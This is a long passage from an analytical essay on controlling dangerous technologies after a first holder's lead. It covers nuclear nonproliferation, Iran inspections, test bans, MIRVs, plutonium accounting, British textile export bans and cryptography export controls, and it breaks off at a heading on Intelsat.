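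In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Scott Kemp found that small teams in many countries had built working centrifuges, often without foreign help and with fairly ordinary workshop equipment. He concluded that export controls could no longer be the main barrier to the bomb, since many countries could make the machines themselves, and that policy should focus on why governments want nuclear weapons.

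Abdul Qadeer Khan's sales showed how badly export controls could fail, even against countries that wanted to buy the technology. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm connected with Europe's centrifuge programme. He took designs home to Pakistan, which used centrifuges to enrich uranium for bombs. From the 1980s he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through workshops and trading companies in several countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group set rules for governments, but Khan bought from private firms and individuals, some of whom made parts in countries outside the group.

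Khan's customers did less with the technology than one might expect. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, much of what it had bought was still in crates. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 and took almost twenty years to enrich uranium in a working chain of centrifuges. It may be that only countries with capable engineers can make good use of a smuggler, and that those countries don't need one. If so, Khan's sales are weaker evidence that the technology spreads easily than the home-grown programmes Kemp describes.

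The ability to make bomb material spread well beyond the countries that made bombs. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all learned to build centrifuges and have no nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog count about ten technologically advanced members of the treaty with complete knowledge of how to produce nuclear fuel. It is therefore hard to attribute the controls' success to a small number of countries being able to make bomb material. But the number of countries with weapons stayed small, and the strongest of them had the means and the motive to enforce the rules. The record fits a narrower version of the claim, that control depends mainly on agreement among a few powerful enforcers.

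### A regime under strain

In recent years the enforcers have often disagreed. The treaty's members review it about every five years, and the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. One important cause, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

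The five recognised nuclear powers did work together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their own weapons, according to Flatoff and Kimball. Their shared interest in keeping their arsenals has lasted better than their willingness to enforce the rules on others. The treaty remains legally in force without a conference document, but countries without nuclear weapons may be less willing to keep their own commitments under it if the five do so little to disarm.

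Iran is the most serious case. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. A second war began in February 2026. In November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in 2025, and that in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

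Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, that stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten and a half times the 25 kilograms that count as a significant quantity. Iran would still have had to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90 percent. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it cannot verify this.

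Inspectors also no longer have an unbroken record of where the material has been. Even if Iran let them in tomorrow, they would have to reconstruct what had happened to it since June 2025, and the bombing may have destroyed some of the evidence. In its November report, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency acknowledges that it cannot conclude that Iran has kept all its declared material in peaceful use. This does not prove that Iran is building a bomb.

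The Iranian government has reasons to keep inspectors out whether or not it is hiding weapons work. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued in late November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Soviet leaders had feared in 1946 that attackers would use inspectors' maps to choose targets. Other governments have now seen two nuclear powers bomb inspected plants, whether or not the attackers used information from inspections. Some Iranian politicians and clerics want to reconsider membership of the treaty, according to *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) by PressTV, which is Iranian state media.

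In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, either of which can veto sanctions, voted against. When the board last reported Iran, in 2006, both voted in favour, and the Council later imposed sanctions. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the treaty depends on powerful rivals enforcing it together, this split may do more damage than the failed conference.

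### Could AI make a secret programme easier to hide?

Allison and Herzog worry that artificial intelligence will improve governments' ability to hide a bomb programme faster than it improves inspectors' ability to find one. They model this with two invented indices, *P* for the ability to hide and *D* for the ability to detect. *D* starts at 50 and *P* at 20. *P* then rises continuously towards a ceiling of 120, while *D* rises in two small steps over ten years. They assume that governments start an average of one secret programme every twenty years.

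They also tried a much more ambitious plan, with three large improvements in detection in the first six years. The table gives the expected number of programmes that escape detection in ten years. Allison and Herzog work out the overtaking date for the slowest case, and the dates for the other two cases follow from their equations.

| Time for hiding tools to double at first | Hiding overtakes detection after | Undetected programmes, small improvements | Undetected programmes, large improvements |
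|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

With the fastest growth, better detectors hardly help, because hiding still overtakes detection within about a year and a half. If governments notice that cheating has become easier and more of them try it, the expected number of undetected programmes rises from 0.40 to 1.44, which means a 76 percent chance of at least one. Large improvements in detection reduce that number only to 0.90. Allison and Herzog conclude that, at such speeds, restricting the tools or reducing governments' desire for the bomb would do more good than better detectors.

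These figures depend mostly on the date when hiding overtakes detection. In the model, detection is almost certain before that date, and its chance falls to about 10 percent soon afterwards. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.9 and then by the years left in the decade nearly reproduces the small-improvement results. In the slowest case 3.7 years are left, which gives 0.17. The date depends on starting values and growth rates that Allison and Herzog chose for plausibility, and they don't present the model as a forecast.

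The growth rates are the weakest part. They come from measures such as the spread of 3D printing and improvements in computer chips and AI models, and there is little evidence that the ability to hide an enrichment plant improves nearly as fast. An AI system can help design a warhead, but it doesn't supply the uranium. The worry is more convincing for centrifuge parts, because a government that can make them at home doesn't have to order them from foreign suppliers, who might report it.

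## Which limits become harder to verify once a weapon has been tested, deployed or stockpiled?

The controls that followed the monopoly mostly dealt with countries that had no bomb. Limiting the weapons of countries that already have them is harder, and how hard depends on what the other side has to check. Other countries can often detect a test from thousands of miles away, but nobody can see a warhead inside a missile from outside, and even the owner of a large plutonium stock may not know exactly how much there is. Several limits that would have been easy to check early on therefore became hard to check later, sometimes while only one country had the weapon.

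### A test ban before the first hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. When Truman ordered work on it to go ahead in January 1950, nobody knew how to build one or whether it was possible.

Three months earlier the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, had proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought that "available physical means" would very probably reveal a test even without inspectors. McGeorge Bundy, who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, reconstructed the episode in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and found no record that anyone had asked the two men to elaborate.

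The idea came back in 1952, after physicists had found a promising design. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament that included Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, deputy director of the CIA. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952), the members made Oppenheimer chairman on 6 May and decided to ask Bundy to be their executive secretary, so Bundy was writing about a cause he had worked for.

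The panel wanted the United States to postpone its first hydrogen bomb test, planned for November, and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test one. A government could not be sure that such a weapon worked without exploding one, and the explosion would send radioactive debris across borders. The Americans had discovered the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by sampling the air. A test ban largely avoided the transparency-security trade-off, because neither side had to admit inspectors.

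The panel also thought that a successful American test would push the Soviets to work harder, since it would prove that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and that the debris might give them clues about the design. It argued that the United States could safely wait because it was so far ahead in ordinary atomic bombs.

Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, made the main case against the proposal. He expected the Soviets to use a ban to catch up in secret and then break it with their own test. He doubted that the Americans could always monitor a ban from outside, and he was sure the Soviets would refuse inspectors if outside monitoring failed. He also hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviet Union into accepting disarmament.

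Nitze was right that a test ban would not have stopped either country from doing calculations or building a device. But the physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the Americans could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion and still had plenty of time to match it. If he was right, such work would have mattered less than Nitze feared. Bundy accepted York's technical judgement but thought any president would have suffered heavy political damage if the Soviets had seemed to pull ahead while the Americans held back.

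Nitze's hope of frightening the Soviets did not come true. In August 1953 they tested a device that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 they dropped a full hydrogen bomb from an aircraft.

The proposal had almost no supporters in the government. Notes at the Truman Library (1952) show that in early September the panel's members wondered whether to submit a report at all, because a journalist might get hold of it. Days later, the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) described the American position in disarmament diplomacy as "unusually favorable", which gave little reason to try a new one. Acheson and Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, dismissed the panel's plan at a meeting in October. Lovett suggested destroying the papers, and nobody took the plan to Truman.

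The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. Bundy wrote that a ban meant to keep such weapons from existing had to come before that test, "then or never". This may slightly overstate the case, because the device weighed about 80 tons, no aircraft could carry it, and officials expected to need another 18 months to put weapons into the stockpile. A ban signed in early 1953 would still have made it hard for either country to be confident that a usable bomb would work. But it would have been a much worse deal for the Soviets, who would have had to stop when only the Americans had shown they could build a thermonuclear device.

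Stalin might well have refused in 1952 too, and Bundy did not claim otherwise. He complained that neither government ever asked the other. The proposal is still useful evidence about timing. The United States ended the chance of a ban before the first test by carrying out that test. No other country had anything similar at the time, so the chance was not lost because the technology had spread.

### How many inspections would have been enough?

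Governments could still detect large atmospheric tests after 1952, so a ban on them remained easy to monitor, though it would have achieved less. In 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to nuclear testing, and Eisenhower asked his officials to study a halt to hydrogen bomb tests. In a paper published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that they had no reason to expect the Soviets to keep such an agreement in good faith, and that they expected one limit to create pressure for others. The administration decided against a halt.

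Monitoring became harder as weapons designers learned to test underground. A buried explosion can release little or nothing into the air, and its main sign is a tremor that may look like a small earthquake. Explosions elsewhere were easier to detect. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, an assessment from the early 1960s, Fisk estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting an underwater explosion of 0.2 to 0.4 kilotons near the Soviet Union or China, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. He also expected a substantial ability to detect 5-kiloton explosions high above the earth if research then under way succeeded within three years.

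A complete test ban therefore needed inspectors who could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and the two governments could not agree how many visits to allow. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. The Soviets believed that an American negotiator had told them three would do, which he denied. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

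An invented example shows how much the difference might have mattered. Suppose instruments record 60 unexplained tremors in a year, of which five are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random but always recognise a test when they visit one. With three visits, the chance that they find at least one of the five is

1 − (55/60 × 54/59 × 53/58) ≈ 0.23

With seven visits, the probability of exposure is about 0.47. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious sites first. Seven visits give better odds than three, but neither number makes exposure nearly certain, and a government cannot calculate whether a 47 percent risk of exposure would deter its rival.

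Khrushchev also saw the visits as a chance for espionage. The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain in August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The nuclear powers continued to develop warheads through underground tests for decades.

Monitoring nuclear tests became harder when they moved underground and then easier again, partly because instruments improved and partly because Soviet leaders changed their minds. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, mention joint experiments in which American and Soviet scientists tried out methods of measuring nuclear tests, and both governments revised their views of what the instruments could do. By 1982, according to Bundy, the Soviets had also accepted on-site inspection in principle.

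### Missiles with several warheads

A limit on the next weapon was even harder to verify, because it depended on something that satellites could not detect. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring stage called a bus. Once the rocket has burned out, the bus aims, releases a warhead, changes course slightly and releases another, so one missile can hit several targets many miles apart. The Americans wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

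Developing such a system required many test flights, which the other side could watch. Radars could track several objects leaving the bus one after another, and aircraft, ships and ground stations could pick up the radio signals that test missiles sent back to their engineers. A ban on flight tests would therefore have been fairly easy to monitor from outside.

A limit on the number of warheads per missile becomes harder to verify once a missile has been tested with several. Satellites can count silos, but the warheads sit under a nose cone, so a silo looks the same whether its missile carries one or three. If a country has 1,000 silos with missiles that it has tested with three warheads, those silos may hold anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 warheads.

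The first MIRV flight tests came at a bad time, between the announcement of arms talks and their start. On 1 July 1968 President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on limiting strategic weapons. On 16 August the United States flew its first two MIRV missiles, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon. A few days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed the talks. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened in November 1969 under President Nixon.

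By then some Americans were worried about losing the chance. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both countries to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. That month the American negotiators in Vienna offered to ban MIRVs, and the Soviets replied with a ban of their own:

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
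| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the ground | Required | None |

Each offer suited the country that made it. The Americans had been testing for twenty months, so under their plan they could have built MIRVs and stored them, while the Soviets could not have learned how to make them work. Under the Soviet plan, the Soviets could have finished their tests, and the Americans would have been unable to check whether factories were producing the weapon. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes this as seeking advantage and notes that a state can do so even with identical limits on both sides, by choosing to limit a technology that helps its rival more.

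The American demand for inspectors made agreement even less likely, because Moscow had been refusing them since 1946. The Nixon administration had some reason to ask for them, since the Soviets had been testing the SS-9, a large missile, with three warheads that fell in a pattern. Some Pentagon analysts thought it could already hit three separate silos. If they were right, a ban on further tests would have come too late on the Soviet side as well. Most later assessments found that the warheads could not be aimed independently.

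The United States began deploying MIRVs on Minuteman III in June 1970 and on Poseidon the following year. The SALT agreements of May 1972 did not limit MIRVs. They included the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which sharply limited the missile defences that MIRVs were meant to defeat, but by then the US armed forces had the weapon and wanted to keep it. The Soviet Union flight-tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and had them in silos by about 1975. Soviet missiles were bigger, so they could carry more warheads. The largest, the SS-18, could carry ten, compared with three for Minuteman III.

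Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. He was defending a new agreement that would have let each side put MIRVs on 1,320 missiles, so he had a reason to suggest that the problem predated it. But he was also criticising his own work, which makes the remark more believable.

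The United States was the only country with tested MIRVs for about five years. It could probably have had a ban that outsiders could monitor if it and the Soviet Union had agreed to one before August 1968, when neither had tested MIRVs. Once the American tests had succeeded, the same ban would have preserved the American lead, so the Soviets had little reason to accept it, and even less as testing continued. The United States could use its lead in bargaining only if it was willing to destroy what it had built or let the Soviets catch up.

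### What it cost to rebuild the count

Limits on MIRVs remained possible after the technology spread. Satellites could not show whether a particular missile carried MIRVs, so SALT II, which President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, relied on flight tests. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Each side could therefore count the other's MIRVed missiles by identifying their type and checking its test record, without knowing what each missile carried.

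The rule worked by counting some weapons that did not exist. A missile tested with three warheads counted as if it carried three, even if it carried only one. The Soviets also had to count every silo in two missile fields in Ukraine as a MIRV silo, although some held single-warhead missiles, because the silos looked too similar to tell apart.

This worked only if flight tests stayed visible. SALT II barred the two countries from encrypting test signals where that would interfere with verification, but Egel and Vaynman write that the Soviets broke the treaty by encrypting data. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both countries said for several years that they would observe its limits. Egel and Vaynman also point out that the Soviet violations did not prevent later treaties.

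Inspectors visited missile bases under those treaties. Under START I, signed in 1991, they could check that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty assigned to its type. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, they counted the warheads actually on board. The inspectors chose a missile, and the host country removed its nose cone and covered the warheads so that they could be counted without revealing their design. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one, and allowed 18 inspections a year.

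Verification remained possible after MIRVs were deployed, which undercuts much of the case for acting before deployment. Forty years after the Americans put MIRVs in silos, Russian officers were letting American inspectors count warheads on Russian missiles. The two countries also signed START II in 1993, which would have removed MIRVs from all land-based missiles. It never took effect, largely because of a dispute over missile defence, but the negotiators had worked out how to verify compliance.

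The rebuilt system was fragile, however, because New START needed each government to keep letting foreign inspectors into its bases, whereas a ban on flight tests would have needed only radars and antennas that each country already had. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Each side can still count the other's silos by satellite, but without inspections it cannot directly check how many warheads are on the other's missiles, and both have spare warheads in storage that they could add.

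### Plutonium and the baseline

For nuclear material, the uncertainty in the baseline grows with the stock. Suppose inspectors can establish past plutonium production to within 0.5 percent. The last column divides the amount in doubt by the IAEA's 8-kilogram significant quantity:

| Plutonium produced | Amount in doubt | Significant quantities in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilograms | 0.5 kilograms | 0.06 |
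| 10 tonnes | 50 kilograms | 6 |
| 100 tonnes | 500 kilograms | 62 |

If a new producer declared its 100 kilograms, inspectors could be fairly confident that it had not kept back enough for a bomb, but a producer with 100 tonnes could hide enough for about 62 bombs within the margin of error.

The calculation assumes that all the errors go in the same direction, as they would if a plant's instruments always read slightly high. Random errors partly cancel out. If workers weighed the 100 tonnes in 1,000 batches of 100 kilograms, with an independent error of 0.5 kilograms each time, the typical error in the total would be 0.5 × √1,000, or about 16 kilograms. That is enough for two bombs, but much less than if all the errors went in the same direction.

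Many of the errors in old production records are of the first kind. Early instruments were poor, and plants lost plutonium in pipes and waste without measuring it properly. When the US government published its own accounts in 1996, it reported that it had acquired about 111 tonnes of plutonium since 1944 and that its books and its measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities. Such a gap can appear without any theft. An American official who accepted this about US records would have trouble treating a similar gap in Russia's accounts as proof of cheating, but could not rule cheating out either.

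Inspectors can also check production records against the reactor itself. Neutrons slowly change trace elements in a reactor's graphite, so samples from the core can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor made over its life. This method may be accurate to within a few percent, which is useful for a small programme but leaves tonnes of plutonium in doubt for a very large one. It also works only if the owner has not destroyed the core.

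Errors in these records also build up during a monopoly. If the American nuclear monopoly had lasted until 1970, inspectors would have had only one country's records to examine, but those records would have contained twenty-five years of errors. Anyone counting AI chips after years of sales would have a similar but smaller problem.

### How inspectors checked South Africa's past

South Africa shows how well inspectors can reconstruct a country's history when its government helps them. It built six atomic bombs from highly enriched uranium in the 1980s, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material without mentioning the bombs, and the IAEA began to check whether the declaration was complete. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993.

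The material had come from one pilot enrichment plant, which the government had closed in early 1990. Inspectors went through years of its daily operating records. All the uranium-235 that enters such a plant must end up in the enriched product, the depleted waste or the equipment, so the inspectors could compare what went in with what came out.

The waste was hard to account for because there was so much of it. If a hypothetical plant has produced 400 tonnes of waste and misjudged the share of uranium-235 in it by 0.01 percentage points, its estimate of the uranium-235 in that waste will be off by 40 kilograms. That is well over a significant quantity, so a small measurement error can look like a bomb's worth of missing uranium.

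The inspectors found an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance. After further work on the records and the waste, they concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. They also interviewed people from the weapons programme, visited its buildings and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. The government had told them they could go anywhere at any time, within reason.

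Inspectors could not prove that South Africa had kept nothing from its nuclear weapons programme, and the government had destroyed many of the programme's documents before they arrived. Most other governments accepted the inspectors' findings anyway, because the programme was small, the records agreed with the physical evidence and South Africa had an obvious interest in being believed.

North Korea had made much less material when inspectors arrived in 1992, but its government did not want them to work out its production history. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Chemical analysis of samples from the plant suggested that workers had separated plutonium several times. The inspectors asked to visit two sites where they expected to find waste that would settle the matter, and North Korea refused. In March 1993, it said it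 would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

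## What did other first holders do with their lead?

Nuclear weapons are an unusual case for testing a general claim about leads, because they need rare material and hardly anyone except a government wants one. Other first holders have had spinning machines, codes, satellites, armed drones and a method of splicing genes. These five cases are not a random sample. All are well documented, and in each somebody openly tried to control the technology. That may make control look harder than it is, since a secret that never leaked leaves few records.

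### How long a lead lasts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), lists the dates when countries acquired six strategic technologies of the Cold War. He puts the gaps between first and second holder at 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. The first seven rows of this table check his dates, and the rest add other technologies:

| Technology | First holder | Second holder | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
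| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, first full test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile, in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months |
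| Intercontinental missile, full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Missile with MIRVs, in service | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |
| Dreadnought battleship, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 months |
| Geostationary communications satellite | United States, August 1964 | Soviet Union, March 1974 | 115 months |
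| Public-key encryption, working method | Britain, November 1973 | American academics, April 1977 | 41 months |
| Stealth combat aircraft, in service | United States, October 1983 | China, 2017 | About 34 years |
| Armed drone, used in combat | United States, October 2001 | Israel, about 2004 | About 3 years |

Bostrom's gaps are accurate, but several depend on what counts as having the technology. For long-range missiles, the definition even changes who led, since the Soviet Union was first to fly one over its full range and the United States was first to put one into service. Bostrom's table counts the partial-fusion device of August 1953 as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, which would cut the lag to nine months. The first American in space made only a short suborbital flight, and no American orbited the earth until February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

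The United States already had a satellite programme when Sputnik went up, so the short lags do not show that a rival can copy something in four months. Leads could last much longer where nobody was racing. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about the year 600, and Europeans did not learn how until the eighteenth century.

Bostrom points out that having more competitors shortens a lead only weakly. Suppose that rival projects finish at times that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years, and that none learns from another. The winner then leads by 27 months on average with two projects, 13 months with ten, and about 9 months with a hundred. In practice, followers usually learn from the leader, if only that the technology is possible.

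### Why some technologies spread slowly

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast a technology spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it well. The financial cost matters less when the technology also has a commercial market.

Horowitz expects a first holder to keep its advantage longest when a technology is expensive and calls for a new kind of organisation. If the technology is cheap but still calls for that change, a newcomer may overtake the established powers. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a navy to reorganise. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, yet the American and Japanese navies did more to work out how to fight with a fleet of them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older armed groups with settled habits often did not take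 it up. Nuclear weapons are expensive, but existing air forces and navies could adopt them without changing much.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (2018–19), argue that weapons have also become harder to copy. Germany could match Britain's *Dreadnought* within three years because its shipyards and gun makers already had most of the necessary skills. A modern combat aircraft has hundreds of thousands of parts and millions of lines of software, and small errors in how they fit together can ruin it. Much of the knowledge needed to build one exists only in the experience of teams that have solved such problems. A spy can steal a drawing of a jet engine but cannot learn from it how to cast turbine blades that survive the heat.

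China's long struggle to build good engines for its J-20 stealth fighter supports the argument that complex weapons are hard to copy. But China now has J-20s in large numbers, and it flew two new tailless combat aircraft in December 2024, which makes the argument look less secure. Complexity seems to have delayed China by decades without stopping it. The argument also concerns rivals that want to match the leader's best weapon, and many buyers are content with something worse.

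### Britain's spinning machines

From about 1770 Britain led the world in spinning cotton by machine. Parliament had already banned the export of knitting frames in 1695, when people considered such machinery a secret craft. The historian David Jeremy, in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973), counts ten major laws that Parliament had passed by 1799 against exporting machines or luring skilled workers abroad. An official notice in The Gazette extended the ban to parts, models and plans.

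Simple machines spread abroad quickly anyway. James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny, a hand-driven frame that spun several threads at once, in 1770. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and had built a jenny in Philadelphia by the following year. Richard Arkwright's water-powered mills took longer to spread. He opened the first in 1771, a German merchant was running a copy near Düsseldorf by about 1784, and Samuel Slater started one in Rhode Island in 1790. Slater had left Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania was paying rewards to people who brought such skills.

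Slater took experience with him but no machine. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule, a newer and more complicated machine, to Philadelphia, but Hague could not put it together. Jeremy's later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, concludes that the technology travelled mainly with migrant workers. He thinks the greatest barrier to its spread was manufacturers' secrecy, which did not depend on customs officers.

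The government could do little to keep those workers at home. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* reports that French employers recruited them throughout the eighteenth century. When a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his tools, customs officers there asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get away. They laughed when he answered that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it. In 1824 a parliamentary committee called the laws against emigration "both unjust and impolitic", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament repealed them that year but kept the ban on exporting many machines.

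*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) describes a policy that grew more contradictory from then on. Mechanics could now legally emigrate but not take with them the machines they knew how to build. The Board of Trade licensed some exports and refused others. Smugglers sent machines out in pieces, and when customs officers seized a few parts, only the original owner wanted them and bought them back for almost nothing.

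William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, moved to end Britain's ban on exporting machinery in August 1843. His calculation, recorded in Hansard, shows how to measure what a control achieves. Foreign manufacturers paid 20 to 30 percent more than British ones for machines of equal quality. If Britain lifted the ban, they would still pay for carriage and import duty, so they would save only 5 to 10 percent. Opponents of export had put the cost of machinery at no more than 5 percent of the value of the cloth. The ban therefore put foreign cloth at a disadvantage of at most a quarter to half of one percent of its value.

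Meanwhile Belgium had built its own machine industry. Its machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though Gladstone admitted that 1838 was an exceptional year. When Britain began licensing exports of cotton machinery, machine makers in Zurich reportedly stopped making it because they could not compete. Britain still banned exports of flax machinery. Zurich buyers would reportedly order it from Leeds if the makers could export it without risk, and from France and Belgium if not. This contrast is the best evidence that the ban pushed buyers towards foreign suppliers, but it comes from a petition by British machine makers who wanted the ban lifted.

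Charles Hindley, who represented a spinning town, replied that nobody had seriously tried to enforce the law. He said the government could have required machine makers to register everything they built, and that their workmen always knew which orders were for export. He had a point, because workshops are easier to monitor than a coastline. But by 1843 several other countries had workshops too. The economist Joshua Rosenbloom notes that the United States, a minor producer of cotton textiles in 1800, was the world's second largest by mid-century, and that Americans led the development of ring spinning, a newer method.

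Britain's early bans may have slowed the spread of its technology, since Americans took nearly twenty years to get a mill like Arkwright's running, but it is uncertain how much of that delay the law caused. Even in the 1820s, British experts disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. The London engineer Henry Maudslay thought drawings from an encyclopaedia would be enough, while Manchester manufacturers insisted that a full-size example was necessary.

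### Codes that anyone can write down

After the Second World War, the American National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, knew far more about codes than anyone outside government. Their hardest problem was delivering keys, because two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages, and a large army needed a great many keys.

In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ suggested that the receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in 1973. GCHQ kept the discovery secret and made little use of it. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976. The next year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found essentially the same method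 as Cocks. GCHQ did not acknowledge until 1997 that its staff had made these discoveries first.

The method, now called RSA, can be shown with small numbers. The receiver publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 private. To send the message 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original message. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private number. Real keys replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one of those.

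Border inspections cannot stop the spread of a cryptographic method that can be described in a paragraph. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to a professional engineering society, warning that presenting cryptography research to foreigners might break arms export law. Hellman's group presented its work anyway. Some researchers later agreed to let the NSA see papers before publication, but the agency could only ask them to withhold material.

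American law could still restrict companies. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let firms export software only with short keys, typically of 40 binary digits (bits). A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days using spare time on ordinary computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that American customers could buy would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

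Foreign buyers had alternatives to weak American products. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon appeared abroad. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export for people overseas to scan back into a computer. A 1999 George Washington University survey found more than 800 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of its export limits in January 2000. Later that year it picked a Belgian design as the basis for its new encryption standard.

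The export limits on strong encryption did not keep it from determined foreigners, and people usually call them a failure. But they slowed its use in ordinary software for most of a decade, which helped agencies that intercepted communications in bulk. They also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could make browsers use them.

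The NSA had more success with a quieter use of its lead. In the 1970s it helped IBM design the Data Encryption Standard, which banks around the world adopted. The final version had a key of only 56 bits, and critics thought the agency wanted it short enough to break. But the design also resisted differential cryptanalysis, a powerful codebreaking method that academics did not publish until about 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith revealed in 1994 that his team had known of the method by 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. The agency therefore knew why the standard was strong some sixteen years before its users did.

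### Satellites and the terms of Intelsat

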